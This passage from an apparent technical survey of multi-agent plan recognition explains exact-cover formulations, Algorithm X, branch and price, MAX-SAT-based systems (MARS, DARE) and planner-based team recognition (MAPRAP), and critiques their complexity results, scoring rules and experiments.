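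The paper concludes that the correct plan ranks reliably in the top 10 percent even under severe noise, but "reliably" fits only the results with moderate noise. With 50 percent noise, the average rank of 5.2 supports the conclusion, but the standard deviation was 12.4, compared with 1.2 with 10 percent noise. Since no plan can rank above first, a spread that large means that the correct plan sometimes ranked far down the list. For example, if it came first in 90 trials and 43rd in the other ten, the average would be 5.2 and the standard deviation 12.6.

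In a library of 100 plans, a top-10-percent shortlist lets the slower recognizer check 10 plans instead of 100. When the observer considers 12 teams together, shortlisting cuts the number of combinations by a factor of a trillion. But the chance of a mistake also grows with the number of teams. If each team's shortlist had a 90 percent chance of containing the correct plan, independently of the others, all 12 would contain it only 28 percent of the time. An observer that never looked beyond the shortlists would then be removing correct plans again.

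A shortlist is much less useful to a person who wants to know what a squad is doing, because a tenth of a library of 10,000 plans is 1,000 plans. The noise test used only one library size, so it does not show whether the correct plan would stay in the top tenth of a much larger library. It also corrupted only the behaviour labels and left every agent in its correct team. Mistakes in team assignment could do more harm, because the table of splits depends on knowing which agents left which team.

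## Explaining a trace with a library of team plans

In *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010) have the observer choose teams and plans together, whereas Sukthankar and Sycara's plan recognizer takes the teams as given. The observer looks for a single hypothesis that accounts for every action of every agent exactly once.

### Traces and plans as matrices

In this model, the trace is a matrix with a row for each time step and a column for each agent, and each cell holds one action. A team plan is a smaller matrix whose rows are consecutive time steps and whose columns are roles. For example, a plan with three rows and two columns describes what two teammates do over three steps. The plan library is a list of these smaller matrices.

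A plan occurs in the trace if the observer can pick consecutive time steps and one agent for each role so that every cell of the plan matches the trace. Any agent can fill any role. An explanation is a set of plan occurrences that covers every cell of the trace exactly once. Each plan has a value, which could reflect how common it is, and the observer looks for the explanation with the highest total value.

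In one example, four agents act for four steps, so the trace has 16 cells. In the first step, agents 1 and 2 carry out a one-step plan together while agent 4 carries out a one-step plan alone. These three agents then form a team for a three-step plan. Agent 3 works alone and carries out a two-step plan twice. The five plan occurrences cover 2, 1, 9, 2 and 2 cells, so they explain the whole trace. Teams can therefore change during the trace without any special rule for splitting or merging.

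### Two words and a misleading third

Banerjee and Kraemer (2011), in *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, show how this requirement can reveal the teams. Four robot arms work in two teams, each with its own set of five lettered blocks. In both sets, A starts on T, R starts on X, and E stands alone. One team spells TAR from top to bottom and the other spells AXE. The observer sees what each arm does but not which set of blocks it is using:

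| Step | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift R off X | Lift A off T | Lift R off X | Lift A off T |
| 2 | Put down R | Put down A | Put down R | Put down A |
| 3 | | | | Pick up X |
| 4 | Pick up A | Pick up T | Pick up A | Put X on E |
| 5 | Put A on R | | Put A on X | |
| 6 | | Put T on A | | |

Arms 1 and 2 appear to build TAR, and arms 3 and 4 appear to build AXE. But arms 2 and 3 also appear to build TAX. Arm 3 clears X and puts A on it, and arm 2 then puts T on A. Each of the three words accounts for eight of the 16 actions, so an observer that looked only at arms 2 and 3 would have no reason to doubt they were a team.

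TAX leaves the actions of arms 1 and 4 unexplained. Arm 1 has put A on R, and arm 4 has put X on E. Neither arm has completed a word alone, and together they have built two unfinished stacks. Even if the observer allows unfinished plans, its best explanation for these actions is that arms 1 and 4 had started on AXE, which accounts for seven of their eight actions but not for arm 1 putting A on R. If TAR, AXE and TAX are the only possible goals, only TAR and AXE together explain every action.

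Explaining every action can also lead the observer to an unlikely plan when a more common one fits some of the agents. *Efficient Context Free Parsing of Multi-agent Activities for Team and Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2012) gives an example in which one agent collects money, another stands guard and a third threatens people, and then all three drive away. The first two agents fit a routine pickup by an armoured car, but only a bank robbery fits all three. Pickups are much more common, so an observer that could leave actions unexplained would always choose the pickup and ignore the third agent. An observer that must explain every action infers a robbery because no other plan explains the threats, whereas in Kautz's example it inferred a robbery because that explanation needed fewer plans.

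### Why several agents make this hard

Banerjee and colleagues prove that finding such an explanation is NP-complete by relating it to the exact cover problem. Given a set and a list of its subsets, the task in exact cover is to decide whether some of the subsets together contain each element exactly once. Suppose the set is the numbers 1 to 6 and the subsets are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. The first and third subsets are a solution. A search that begins with {2, 3, 4} fails because both of the other subsets overlap it.

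This problem becomes plan recognition if each number is replaced with an agent that has a unique sequence of actions, and each subset with a team plan made up of its members' sequences. Three possible actions and two time steps give nine sequences, which is enough for six agents. Since no two agents behave alike, each plan can match only the agents it was written for, and explaining the trace means solving the original exact cover problem. A fast method for every plan recognition problem of this kind would therefore also solve exact cover quickly, and exact cover is NP-complete. Since a proposed explanation is also easy to check, this kind of plan recognition is NP-complete too.

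The proof uses a library in which every plan is written out in full. Researchers already knew that recognizing a single agent's plans can be NP-complete when the library is compact, with one entry standing for many possible sequences. For example, a plan whose ten steps can happen in any order has 3,628,800 sequences when written out. With one agent, the length of this list is the main source of difficulty, and matching a trace against the list takes time polynomial in its length. With many agents, the problem is NP-complete even when the library is already written out, every plan is for a team of three, and no agent's sequence appears in more than three plans.

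One agent is easy because its trace is a single sequence, and each occurrence is an interval of time. The observer can work from left to right. If best(t) is the highest value of any explanation of the first t steps, then

best(t) = max [best(t − length(P)) + v(P)]

where the maximum is over the plans P that match the steps ending at t, and v(P) is the value of P. With several agents, one team may finish at step 10 while another is in the middle of a plan, so the observer has to keep track of how far it has explained each agent separately. For a trace of 100 steps, there are 101 possible positions for one agent, about a million combinations for three agents and about 10⁴⁰ for 20.

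### Restrictions that make it easier

The number of these combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents, but for a fixed number of agents it grows only polynomially with the length of the trace. This fits the result in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed. If the number can vary, the problem is NP-complete even for a trace with a single time step, where the observer only has to decide who is acting with whom. A polynomial limit can still be far too large to be practical, as the figure for 20 agents shows.

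Restricting which agents can form a team also helps. Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2011), in *New Algorithms and Hardness Results for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, represent an organization as a network of agents and allow a team to form only along an unbroken path through it. If A reports to B and B reports to C, A and C cannot form a team without B. In a chain of command with 20 agents, this reduces the number of possible teams from more than a million to 210.

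| Agents and teams | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One agent, one plan at a time | Polynomial |
| One agent that switches between unfinished plans | NP-complete |
| Any number of agents in fixed teams of one or two | Polynomial |
| Any number of agents in fixed teams that can have three or more members | NP-complete |
| Fixed teams within a chain of command, or within a hierarchy with a limited number of levels | Polynomial |
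| Changing teams within a chain of command | NP-complete |

Teams of two are easy because the observer can score every agent alone and every pair, then choose the best set of pairs that do not overlap. This is a standard matching problem with fast solutions, but teams of three have no such solution in general. A leader with several direct subordinates is another easy case, since any team of more than one agent has to include the leader, so there can be only one such team at a time.

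The result for changing teams is limited because its proof uses an unusual scoring rule that does not simply add up the values of the plans. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary sum would make the problem easier when there is a chain of command. They also point out that a lone agent can make an observer's task much harder by switching back and forth between plans. A group gains less from switching because the observer's task is already NP-complete without it.

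### Searching with Algorithm X

When none of these restrictions holds, the observer has to search. Banerjee and colleagues first list every occurrence of every plan as a row in a table of zeros and ones, with a column for each observed action. A 1 means the occurrence covers the action. An explanation is a set of rows with exactly one 1 in each column, so finding one is again an exact cover problem.

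They search this table with Algorithm X, which Knuth (2000) describes in *Dancing Links* as a statement of the obvious trial-and-error approach. The algorithm picks an action and tries each occurrence that covers it. After adding an occurrence to the explanation, it deletes the actions that the occurrence covers and every other occurrence that overlaps it, then repeats the process on what remains. If some action has no occurrence left to cover it, the algorithm undoes its last choice and tries another.

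To shorten the search, Knuth recommends starting with the column that has the fewest 1s, which here is the action with the fewest possible explanations. In one case of a puzzle about fitting 12 pieces onto a chessboard with its centre removed, this rule cut the search from 103,005 positions to 10,421. If the table for the robot arms contains just the three completed words, the rule leaves only one choice at each step. Only TAR covers arm 1's first action, so the algorithm adds TAR. It then deletes TAX, which also uses arm 2, and this leaves AXE as the only way to cover the remaining actions.

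Algorithm X finds every explanation, but the observer wants only the best one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore add branch and bound, which abandons a partial explanation as soon as it can no longer beat the best complete one found so far. To estimate how much value a partial explanation could still gain, the program finds, for each unexplained action, the most valuable occurrence that could cover it, and adds up these values. If no plan has a negative value, this total is never too low, so the search never discards the best explanation.

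The estimate can be much too high, however, because it counts a plan once for every action the plan covers. Suppose the best explanation so far is worth 30, and a partial explanation worth 10 has eight actions left. If only one plan, worth 5, can cover them, the final value will be 15. But the estimate adds 5 for each action, or 40 in total, so the program keeps searching.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the bound on 2,400 random problems, each with 20 agents, 100 time steps and ten possible actions. They filled each trace with random actions, cut it into random pieces and put the pieces in the plan library, so that at least one explanation existed. They then added 50 random plans. They measured work by counting how often the program removed a table entry and later restored it, and compared the counts for reaching the same explanation with and without the bound. The bound tended to save more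 work in problems with more possible explanations.

A companion paper, *Search Performance of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition in a General Model* (Banerjee and Kraemer, 2010), reports less favourable results. It compared running times for 30 agents using three ways of estimating the remaining value. On problems that took less than about three hours, all three were at best slightly faster than searching without a bound, and the differences were not statistically significant. The savings seemed larger on longer problems, but there was little data on those.

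The variety of actions made a much bigger difference. An average problem took about 20 seconds with 20 possible actions, but between 40 minutes and an hour with 14, depending on the method. When there are fewer possible actions, more plans match the trace by accident. A plan with six actions matches six random cells once in 64 million tries if there are 20 possible actions, but once in a million if there are ten. The behavior of a group of agents that all do similar things is therefore harder to explain than that of an equally large group with varied jobs.

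Knuth's method for exact cover solves the same remaining problem again whenever different choices lead to it. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Approach to Counting Exact Covers Based on Decomposability Property*, avoid this repetition by storing partial results. Their program also splits the table into parts that have no columns in common, which it can solve in parallel. It was faster than all the leading methods they compared it with. This could help an observer when two groups of agents have no possible plan in common, though the program counts solutions and would need changes to find the most valuable one. Thomas and colleagues still use branch and bound for team recognition, applying it to scores from a learned policy.

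### Generating occurrences only when they are needed

Algorithm X needs the full list of occurrences before it can start. The list becomes enormous if agents can abandon plans or interleave them (interrupt one plan to work on another and return to it later). Banerjee and Kraemer allow both. They also replace the fixed plan matrices with more flexible plans that specify only which steps must come before others, which the same agent must carry out and which must happen at the same time. For example, one to four arms can follow the same plan for TAR, in five or more time steps.

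Very few of the resulting occurrences are useful. Fourteen agents can take at most 210 actions in 15 steps, so no explanation can contain more than 210 occurrences. In one test with traces of this size, the full list averaged about five million occurrences.

Branch and price, a method from operations research, starts with a small set of occurrences and adds others only if they could improve the explanation. It first treats the choice of occurrences as a linear program. If v(k) is the value of occurrence k and x(k) says how much of it to use, the program maximizes

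Σ v(k) · x(k)

on the condition that, for each action, the x(k) of the occurrences covering it add up to 1. In a real explanation, every x(k) is either 0 or 1. Allowing fractions at first makes the problem much faster to solve.

The solution also gives each action a dual value, which measures how much covering that action contributes to the current total. A new occurrence can improve the total only if it is worth more than the combined dual values of the actions it covers. Suppose the current solution covers four actions with two plans worth 3 each, so the four dual values add up to 6. A single plan that covers all four actions would improve the total if it were worth 8, but not if it were worth 5. The program looks for the occurrence that exceeds its actions' combined dual values by the most, adds it and solves the linear program again. When no occurrence passes the test, none of the millions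 the program never generated could raise the total. Banerjee and Kraemer compare the search to asking for the best next piece of a jigsaw puzzle when the box contains many pieces that do not belong to it.

The solution may still contain fractions. For example, suppose there are three actions and three occurrences, each covering a different pair of the actions. Using half of each occurrence covers every action exactly once, but a valid explanation must use whole occurrences. The program then picks two actions and splits the problem into two branches. In one, a single occurrence must cover both actions, and in the other, no occurrence may cover both. It repeats this process until it finds the best explanation without fractions.

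Finding the best new occurrence is itself difficult, because the program has to match actions in the trace to the steps of a plan while following all the rules about order, timing and roles. Branch and price therefore solves many of these smaller problems to avoid building one very long list of occurrences.

### How far it scales

Banerjee and Kraemer compared branch and price with Algorithm X in two domains adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's experiments. In one, teams of robot arms spelled five words, such as STACK and CRASH, from two starting positions. The other simulated attacks on computer networks. The libraries held only ten and five plans, respectively, and each plan had about 15 steps. Random teams carried out random plans to produce traces of 15 time steps. They ran 30 problems for each setting and stopped any run that reached 12 hours.

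| Domain and plans | Agents | Algorithm X runs stopped at 12 hours | Branch and price runs stopped at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection, interleaved | 8 | 17% | 0% |
| Intrusion detection, interleaved | 14 | 70% | 0% |
| Intrusion detection, interleaved | 40 | Too slow to test | 57% |
| Intrusion detection, not interleaved | 40 | 80% | 0% |
| Block words, interleaved | 14 | 30% | 0% |
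| Block words, interleaved | 40 | Too slow to test | 87% |
| Block words, not interleaved | 40 | 50% | 33% |

With 14 agents and interleaved plans in intrusion detection, Algorithm X had to list about 5.1 million occurrences on average, while branch and price generated about 300. Banerjee and Kraemer report that branch and price was at least 100 times faster in every setting except block words without interleaving. Runs were stopped at 12 hours and counted as finishing then, so the average times understate how slow a method is when many of its runs reached the limit. Branch and price handled 20 agents in every setting without reaching the limit, but it often failed to finish with 40.

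### The best explanation and the true one

The 2010 and 2011 experiments measured how much work it took to find the explanation with the highest value, not how often that explanation identified the true teams. The 2010 traces were random, so there were no true teams to find. The 2011 traces came from known teams with known plans, but the paper reports only running times, stopped runs and numbers of occurrences.

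The values determine whether the best explanation is the true one. In the 2011 paper, they come from a simple probability model with weights that the researchers chose. One part of the model favours small teams, but another makes long plans less likely for small teams, and the chosen weights give this second part the larger effect. If two teams could account for the same number of steps of the same plan over the same period, the model would make the larger one about 2.7 times as likely for each extra member. With different weights, the observer could infer different teams. Adjusting the values in response to feedback might help, but Banerjee and colleagues' 2015 article shows that this is also NP-hard when the number of agents can vary.

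Both experiments also assumed a complete and correct trace and a complete library. These assumptions matter because the observer must explain everything in the trace. If a sensor misreads one action and no plan fits the result, the observer has no explanation for any of the agents, including those it saw perfectly. The 2010 test problems had 2,000 entries each. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, independently of the others, only about 14 percent of such traces would have no errors. Bystanders cause a similar problem, because the observer has to find a plan for them too.

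Banerjee and colleagues (2012) relax the first assumption by giving each entry in the trace a probability for every possible action, so the observer can consider an unlikely reading if it leads to a better explanation overall. They represent a missing entry by making every action equally likely. Zhuo and Li (2011), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition with Partial Team Traces and Plan Libraries*, allow gaps in both the trace and the library, and use a constraint solver to fill them.

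## Filling gaps in the trace by constraint solving

The exact-cover search matches plans against a complete trace, so it cannot handle an entry that the sensors missed. MARS (MultiAgent plan Recognition System), which Zhuo and Li built in 2011, uses a formulation that Albrecht and Stone describe as similar, but it allows any cell of the trace or of a library plan to be blank. Zhuo and Li had in mind settings like military operations, where it is often hard to record everything a team does.

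A blank cell in either the trace or the plan matches anything. Suppose a plan has the second teammate loading a truck in step 3. If the trace is blank there and the rest of the plan fits, the observer can infer that the agent loaded the truck. If the plan is blank there and the trace shows the loading, the two still match. If both are blank, the observer can't tell from the library what the agent did.

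Missing entries in the trace also make false matches more common. With ten possible actions, each missing entry makes a chance match ten times as likely. The observer therefore needs a good way to choose among the remaining explanations, and MARS uses a weighted MAX-SAT solver to do this.

### Weighted MAX-SAT

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each statement in a list meets every constraint in a set. MAX-SAT is the problem of finding an assignment that meets as many constraints as possible. In the weighted version, each constraint has a weight, and the solver maximizes the total weight of the constraints it meets. Constraints that must hold are called hard, and the others are called soft.

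For example, suppose a sensor missed what a hoist did in one step. Block D was on block F beforehand, and another hoist picked up F afterwards, which is possible only if nothing is on F. The soft constraint that the first hoist was idle has a weight of 5, and the soft constraint that it lifted D has a weight of 1. A hard constraint requires that something cleared F in time, and no other hoist was free to do it. The solver therefore fills the gap with the first hoist lifting D, even though the weights alone favor idleness.

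A recognizer built this way does not need its own search method and benefits from any faster solver. The problem is still hard, however, because matching a trace to team plans is NP-complete and MAX-SAT is at least as difficult.

### Replacing the library with an action model

*Action-Model Based Multi-agent Plan Recognition* (Zhuo, Yang and Kambhampati, 2012) introduces DARE (Domain model-based multi-Agent REcognition), which keeps the solver but replaces the plan library with an action model. MARS cannot recognize a plan that its library does not cover, and collecting examples of military team plans uses up ammunition and people's time. An action model is easier to write, or a program can learn one from example plans, and in principle it covers every plan possible in the domain. Zhuo's later book chapter, *Multiagent Plan Recognition from Partially Observed Team Traces*, presents MARS and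 DARE as one framework with two kinds of input.

DARE also needs the complete initial state and a list of candidate goals. Each goal describes what all the agents achieve between them, not what a single team wants, so two independent teams with ten possible goals each would require a list of 100 entries.

In the paper's example, five hoists rearrange seven blocks. At the start, C is on B, E is on D, D is on F, and A and G stand alone. In the goal, C is on B and B is on A, G is on F and F is on D, and E stands alone. The trace covers five steps and has 25 entries: seven actions, eight idle steps and ten blanks. DARE fills five of the blanks with the actions in italics and the other five with idleness:

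| Step | Hoist 1 | Hoist 3 | Hoist 2 | Hoist 4 | Hoist 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off B | | Lift E off D | | Pick up G |
| 2 | | *Pick up B* | *Put down E* | *Lift D off F* | |
| 3 | | Put B on A | *Pick up F* | Put down D | |
| 4 | Put C on B | | Put F on D | | |
| 5 | | | | | *Put G on F* |

The program creates a variable for each entry in the trace. Each variable's value can be idling or any action in the model, applied to any of the blocks. With seven blocks, each variable has about 100 possible values, so there are about 10²⁰ ways to fill the ten blanks.

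Hard constraints rule out nearly all of the possible ways to fill the gaps. Some of these constraints keep every observed entry as it is. The others apply to every precondition of an action and every fact in the goal. Each must be true at the start or made true by an earlier action, and no action in between may make it false.

Hoist 3 puts B on A in step 3, so it must already be holding B. It was not holding B at the start, and C was on top of B until hoist 1 lifted C in step 1. Hoist 3 must therefore have picked up B in step 2. No later action depends on the last missing action, but the goal requires G to be on F. Hoist 5 has held G since step 1, and F does not reach its final place until step 4, so hoist 5 must put G on F in step 5.

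This reasoning depends on the details of the action model. The model printed with the example has a single "hand empty" fact that doesn't specify a hoist. Taken literally, the model would not let hoist 3 pick up B while hoist 1 was still holding C, so each hoist needs its own "hand empty" fact.

DARE must keep every observed entry, so it can handle missing observations but not wrong ones. In *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith instead let the observer discard an observation at a penalty.

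### Scoring the teams

Several ways of filling the blanks may satisfy all the hard constraints. DARE chooses among them with a score for each team. In the version that Zhuo and colleagues tested, a team of m agents that carries out k actions scores

1 / (k + m²)

and the program adds up the scores of all the teams. The square reflects their assumption that larger teams are harder to coordinate. They allow other formulas, as long as the penalty for a combined team is greater than the sum of the penalties for its parts.

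If two agents carry out three actions each, they score 1/(6 + 4), or 0.1, as one team and 1/(3 + 1) each, or 0.5 together, as two teams. DARE would therefore treat them as separate unless something in their actions linked them. Most of this preference comes from adding the teams' scores rather than from squaring m. With m in place of m², the single team would still score only 0.125, and the two teams would still score 0.5.

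The total, which is not a probability, can favour odd explanations. An agent that does nothing scores 1 on its own, which is more than any team that acts can score. If two independent agents carry out five actions each, their total is 0.33, but if one carries out all ten and the other is idle, the total is 1.09. So when the trace doesn't show which of two such agents carried out a missing action, DARE assigns it to the busier one.

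DARE also uses this score to choose between goals. It solves the whole problem once for each candidate goal and returns the goal and team plans with the highest total, without assigning the candidates prior or posterior probabilities. In the blocks example, the first team has two hoists and four actions and the second has three hoists and eight actions, for a total of 1/8 + 1/17, or about 0.18. If a second candidate goal were the same but had no condition on G, hoist 5 would no longer need to put G on F. It would become a separate team with one action, and the total would rise to about 0.73. DARE would choose this less demanding goal, even though it gives hoist 5 no reason to have picked up G.

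The paper defines one soft constraint for each possible way to fill in the whole trace, weighted by its total score. Even with the observed entries fixed, five hoists and five steps would require about 10²⁰ soft constraints. Zhuo and colleagues do not explain how the program avoids writing them all out.

### Who counts as a teammate

Once the blanks are filled, a single rule determines the teams. Two agents are on the same team if one makes a condition true or false and the other has an action that needs that condition. Hoist 1 clears B so that hoist 3 can pick it up, and hoist 3 then puts B where hoist 1 can place C on it. Teams cannot overlap, so these links also join agents that never affect each other directly. For example, hoists 4 and 5 are teammates only because both work with hoist 2.

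Zhuo and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, which identified teams by assuming that all members of a team carry out the same plan. That assumption fails when teammates have different jobs. DARE's rule allows for different jobs and does not require a list of possible teams.

Joining two teams always lowers the total score, so DARE never makes a team larger than the rule requires. The score affects the teams only when the trace has gaps, through the way DARE fills them. When either a teammate or an outsider could have carried out a missing action that the team needed, choosing the outsider would merge two teams and usually lower the score. DARE is therefore biased against finding cooperation in the missing parts of the trace.

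The rule works well for hoists that share a job, but it would classify an opponent's interference as teamwork. Suppose a guard locks a door and a burglar picks the lock and goes through. Locking the door negated a condition the burglar needed to enter, so DARE would put the two on the same team. Counting only helpful effects would not fix this, because locking the door also satisfied a condition for picking the lock.

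One such link is enough to merge two opposing sides. If each side has three agents that carry out nine actions in total, the two teams together score 0.11, while a single team of six scores only 0.02. The correct answer scores six times higher, but DARE must return the wrong one because the rule is a requirement. An observer would need to know whether an agent meant to help before treating these links as evidence of a team.

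DARE can also make the opposite mistake of treating teammates as working alone. It would do this with two drones that search different halves of a city under a joint plan, because neither changes anything the other needs. It would do the same with a lookout at a bank robbery who never does anything, if no action in the model requires a lookout.

### Tests against MARS

Zhuo and colleagues compared the two systems in three domains adapted from planning competitions. The agents were hoists in blocks; trucks, drivers and hoists in driverlog; and exploration vehicles in rovers. Each trace had 50 time steps and 20 to 100 agents, with 50 traces for each number of agents. The researchers randomly removed up to half of the entries and added ten false goals to the true one. MARS had a library of 100 team plans. An answer counted as correct only if the goal and all the team plans were right.

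With 60 agents and no gaps, both systems recognized every trace correctly. Complete traces are relatively easy because the trace and an action model determine the final state, and the interaction rule then determines the teams. Both systems became less accurate as more entries went missing, and MARS did better than DARE when the gaps were large.

When the researchers kept 30 percent of the entries missing and increased the number of agents, accuracy generally fell. MARS was more accurate with few agents, and DARE with many. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that a library makes the solver's problem smaller when there are few agents but larger when there are many. They did not report results for traces with both 100 agents and half the entries missing, so it's unclear which effect would be larger there. Small differences between the systems are also weak evidence that one is more accurate, because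 with 50 traces an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

MARS had a large advantage because its library contained every plan the teams used. Zhuo and colleagues expect DARE to do better when the library is incomplete, but they did not test this. Even a good library could cause many failures by their strict measure, because a single plan missing from the library makes the whole answer wrong.

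A more serious problem is that Zhuo and colleagues define the correct team plans and goal as those that best explain each trace according to the scoring formula. The tests measure how often a program can recover that explanation from an incomplete trace. They don't show whether the formula identifies agents that are really cooperating. The researchers also prove that DARE's answers meet their definition if the solver always finds the best solution, but the proof doesn't show this either.

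Random gaps are also easier to fill than many real ones. When half the entries are missing at random, any given run of ten entries has about a one in a thousand chance of being entirely missing. A blocked camera could easily lose an agent for ten steps, leaving fewer observed actions on either side to constrain what happened.

DARE took about 10 seconds per trace with 20 agents and 14 minutes with 100, according to the curve the researchers fitted to their measurements in the blocks domain. They conclude that running time grows polynomially because polynomial curves fit the data. But they fitted the curves to only five group sizes, and the blocks curve peaks at about 122 agents and then falls, so it provides little evidence about running times for larger groups.

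### When the action model has gaps too

DARE assumes a complete action model. If the model omitted that lifting C clears B, nothing would support hoist 3 picking up B, and the hard constraints would have no solution. *Recognizing Multi-Agent Plans When Action Models and Team Plans Are Both Incomplete* (Zhuo, 2019) extends the approach to this case by using an action model and a plan library together.

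Rieffer-Champlin explains that the library's plans can be missing actions and can leave the objects unspecified, so a single entry such as "lift x off y, then pick up y" can stand for any pair of blocks. The action model, the initial state and the goals can also be incomplete. These omissions could make it impossible to satisfy every constraint, so the method looks for a solution that satisfies as many as it can. In principle, the library and the action model can each make up for gaps in the other. For example, the library entry shows that a hoist can pick up y once x has been lifted off, even if the action model omits the effect that makes this possible.

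Rieffer-Champlin considers this method much more versatile than the exact-cover search but more likely to make wrong inferences, and says its efficiency relative to other library methods is still unclear. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) adds that the method works with plans and observations of a fixed size and assumes that the observer knows when the missing observations occurred. DARE also assumes this, because every blank in its trace has a known agent and time step. Ramírez and Geffner's planner doesn't need this information and can insert any number of actions between two observations.

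How much an incomplete action model hurts recognition depends on how the recognizer uses it. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* tested this for single agents with a recognizer that counted possible landmarks as well as definite ones, and others that it identified from the observations. With 70 percent of the actions visible, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 when the models were 20 percent incomplete and 0.80 when they were 80 percent incomplete. A standard landmark recognizer scored 0.50 and 0.37. Team recognition could be more fragile, because under DARE's rule one effect missing from the model can remove the only link between two teammates, even if their goal is still clear.

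## Using a planner in place of a plan library

DARE gives a constraint solver the whole trace at once. An observer with an action model can also run an ordinary planner for each candidate explanation and compare the costs of the plans it finds, as Ramírez and Geffner's method does for a single agent. Argenta and Doyle (2016), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)*, used this idea to find hidden teams. Two years later, Shvo and colleagues used it for traces with missing and wrong observations. Their system does not look for teams, and MAPRAP cannot discard a wrong observation.

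### Testing a team by what its goal would cost

MAPRAP needs an action model, the complete initial state, a list of agents and a list of candidate goals. It works online and uses no plan library, training examples or priors.

For each possible team and goal, the planner first finds the lowest-cost plan by which that team could reach that goal. When a member of the team acts, the planner looks for the lowest-cost plan that also includes everything the observer has seen the team do. If this plan costs more than the first, some of the team's effort did not help it reach that goal, and MAPRAP permanently drops that combination of team and goal.

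Suppose blocks A, B, C and D stand on a table, and the candidate goals are to put B on A and to put D on C. Each takes two actions. Agent 1 picks up B, and then agent 2 picks up D. If they were a team that wanted B on A, their shortest plan would now take three actions, because picking up D contributes nothing. MAPRAP drops both the team and agent 2 alone for this goal, which leaves only agent 1. For the other goal, it keeps only agent 2. But if the candidates also included the goal of building both stacks, the two agents could still be a team with that goal, and nothing they did later would show whether they were a team or acting separately.

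Argenta and Doyle built two variants. Variant A tests every possible team with every goal, skipping the combinations it has already dropped and the teams whose members have done nothing new. With |G| goals, t time steps and n agents, the planner runs at most

|G| · (t + 1) · (2ⁿ − 1)

times. The last factor is the number of possible teams, and the extra time step is for the baseline. Five agents can form 31 teams, so with 873 goals and 10 steps the limit is 873 × 11 × 31 = 297,693 runs. This already assumes that one team's plan does not depend on what the other teams do. Without that assumption, the program would have to consider whole partitions, and by Argenta and Doyle's formula the limit would be about 12.5 million.

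For each goal, variant B starts with one team of all the agents. When an agent's action raises the cost, the program removes that agent and calculates a new baseline for the rest. It can do this at most four times per goal before only one agent is left, so the limit is 873 × 11 + 873 × 4 = 13,095 runs, about 23 times fewer than for variant A.

But variant B can remove the wrong agent. Suppose two identical keys open a door. Agent 1 picks up one to have it copied, and agent 2 picks up the other to open the door. A team that wanted the door open would not need the second key, so variant B removes agent 2. When agent 1 walks off to the locksmith, variant B removes agent 1 too, leaving nobody to open the door. Variant A would keep agent 2 as a team of one.

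### What the block-stacking tests showed

Argenta and Doyle generated 5,180 random scenarios in Team Blocks, a block-stacking task where each agent controls a gripper and each team builds one stack. The scenarios had one or two teams and up to five agents, and the traces had 5 to 16 actions. One-team scenarios averaged 64 candidate goals and two-team scenarios averaged 873, because the two-team lists included stacks that mixed the teams' blocks. Argenta and Doyle tested the slower variant A on only 280 of the scenarios.

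They measured work by the number of plans the program generated per goal per time step, since running time depends heavily on the planner and the domain:

| Teams | Agents | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.72 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.76 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.71 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.31 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 5 | 14.07 | 1.24 |

Variant B averaged 1.05 plans with several agents, compared with 0.56 with one agent. The average can fall below 1 because the program stops planning for goals it has ruled out. The work for variant A roughly doubled with each added agent, while the number of teams made almost no difference.

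Even variant B needs many planner runs when the list of goals is long. At the rates in the table, a problem with five agents, 873 goals and 10 steps would require about 10,800 plans with variant B and 123,000 with variant A. At one second per plan, variant B would take about three hours and variant A about 34 hours, both too slow for an online observer unless it runs many planners in parallel.

MAPRAP never dropped the correct answer, so its recall was perfect at every step. Precision was much lower with several agents than with one, and most multi-agent traces ended before the program had narrowed its answer to a single hypothesis. Argenta and Doyle attribute this to having fewer observations of each agent and more possible teams. The goals also made the task hard because the candidates included every stacking order of the chosen blocks, and two stacks that differ only at the top look the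 same until the last few moves.

Accuracy rose over the course of the trace, though it too was lower with several agents. But accuracy also counts wrong goals that were correctly rejected. A recognizer that kept the true goal and 49 wrong ones out of 873 would have an accuracy of 94 percent and a precision of 2 percent.

### When the cost test fails

Like Ramírez and Geffner's first method, MAPRAP assumes that no agent wastes a step. If each action independently has a 2 percent chance of being wasteful, a trace of ten actions has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one wasteful action, and one is enough to rule out the true hypothesis.

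Whether an action looks wasteful also depends on how the observer measures cost. Suppose two trucks have to take two packages to the same town. One truck could deliver both in five actions: two to load, one to drive and two to unload. If each truck takes one package, they need six actions but finish sooner. An observer who measures cost by the number of actions would treat the second truck's trip as wasted and conclude that the trucks are not a team, even though they have split the work sensibly.

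MAPRAP also assumes that teams do not interfere with each other, because it plans for each team as if the others did not exist. If one team needs block A and another team puts block C on top of it, a member of the first team has to lift C off. The planner leaves out the other team's move, so it can include this action only by having the first team put C on A itself. These extra moves make the plan longer, and MAPRAP drops the team's true goal. DARE would instead wrongly merge the two teams.

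Argenta and Doyle avoided this problem in their tests by giving each team its own blocks. They acknowledge that assuming this separation rules out competitive settings, which matter for many applications. A decade later, Thomas and colleagues still make this assumption, scoring each team and goal without considering what other teams are pursuing.

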